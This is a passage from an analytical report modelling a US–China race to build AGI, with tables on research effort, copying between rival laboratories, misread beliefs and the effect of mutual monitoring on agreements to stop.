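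A three-player version of the pay-as-you-go race shows how this limits the effect of a foreign sceptic. The next table compares the two-player race with one in which two believers in one country race each other and a sceptic in another country.

| Who is racing | Effort of each believer | Sceptic's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer and sceptic | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Two believers | 0.359 | – | 0.719 |
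| Two believers and a sceptic | 0.376 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| Three believers | 0.409 | – | 1.227 |

If the sceptic comes to believe the breakthrough is near, a lone believer raises its effort by 25%, but two believers already racing each other raise theirs by only 9%. Each of the two already has a serious rival at home, so the foreign player's beliefs matter less. An American laboratory with such a rival would race hard even if every Chinese laboratory thought AGI was fifty years away.

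The foreign player's effort still depends strongly on its belief, rising from 0.096 to 0.409 after conversion. This rise accounts for most of the increase in the total.

In Gan's model, each laboratory's choice also depends on what the other laboratories in its country do. If one of the three slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. A single company that changed its mind about timing or danger would likewise have a limited effect on the race.

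### When rivals learn from each other

Shared research weakens the link between the rivals' beliefs about timing and the gap between them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and learns from the leader's advances. In the scenario's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Learning slows as the follower gets closer, because less remains to copy. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

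Those figures depend on the scenario's assumptions and do not measure how much Chinese laboratories copy, but they show how a sceptic could stay close to a believer without doing much research of its own.

In the earlier two-step race, results leaked to the follower after five years on average, but six months may be more realistic for AI. The next table shows the leader's chance of winning if the true value of λ is 0.5 and only the first step can leak.

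| Who is ahead | No copying | Five years to copy | Six months to copy | Level race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer ahead of sceptic | 99% | 85% | 77% | 75% |
| Sceptic ahead of believer | 53% | 37% | 26% | 25% |

When copying a step takes six months, a one-step lead hardly matters. The believer is more likely to win whether it is a step ahead or a step behind, because it works harder once the two are level. If the sceptic could also copy the final breakthrough within six months, being first would be worth much less, and the believer would have less reason to work hard.

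Gan considers the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its findings on capabilities immediately. In the model, no laboratory can then get ahead and each bears the full danger its research adds, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases are late and incomplete, so they remove only part of the incentive to race.

### When rivals misread each other

The worked examples assume that each side knows what the other believes. The public record makes this doubtful for the United States and China. American Affairs observes that Americans compare the two countries by frontier benchmarks, data centres and AGI timelines, and rarely by the measures China emphasizes. An American who looks only at benchmarks could easily mistake a company that wants to sell cheap, useful models for one racing to build AGI.

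This mistake raises the leader's effort more when coming second brings a loss. In the two-step race, a leading believer that mistakes a sceptical follower for a fellow believer exerts an effort of 0.265 instead of 0.233, or 14% more. If coming second brings a loss as large as the prize, the leader exerts 0.371 instead of 0.232, or 60% more, even though the sceptic behind it has stopped working. Better information about the rival's research would correct the error, but both sides may keep their research secret.

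The extra effort could also make the mistaken belief come true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. A sceptic with a fixed view of λ would hardly respond, but one that took the leader's spending as evidence could become a believer. In the AI race experiment, one player's unsafe move made the other more likely to follow.

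Sarah Kreps expects such errors to continue as long as AGI's arrival remains uncertain. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the long ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation, so faster development could make relations between states more stable. Her argument supports faster development only if the ambiguity is more dangerous than having less time to make AGI safe.

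Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring can make cooperation harder. In their model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that would ever stop. In one example, the chance that it is is only 8%. If a firm needs three units of time on average to notice that the other has stopped, two willing firms can agree to stop together, although racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

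If they need only one unit, the agreement fails. Each firm prefers to keep going for a while to check that the other has stopped, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they need half a unit, a firm can stop first, because a willing rival will notice and follow before gaining much.
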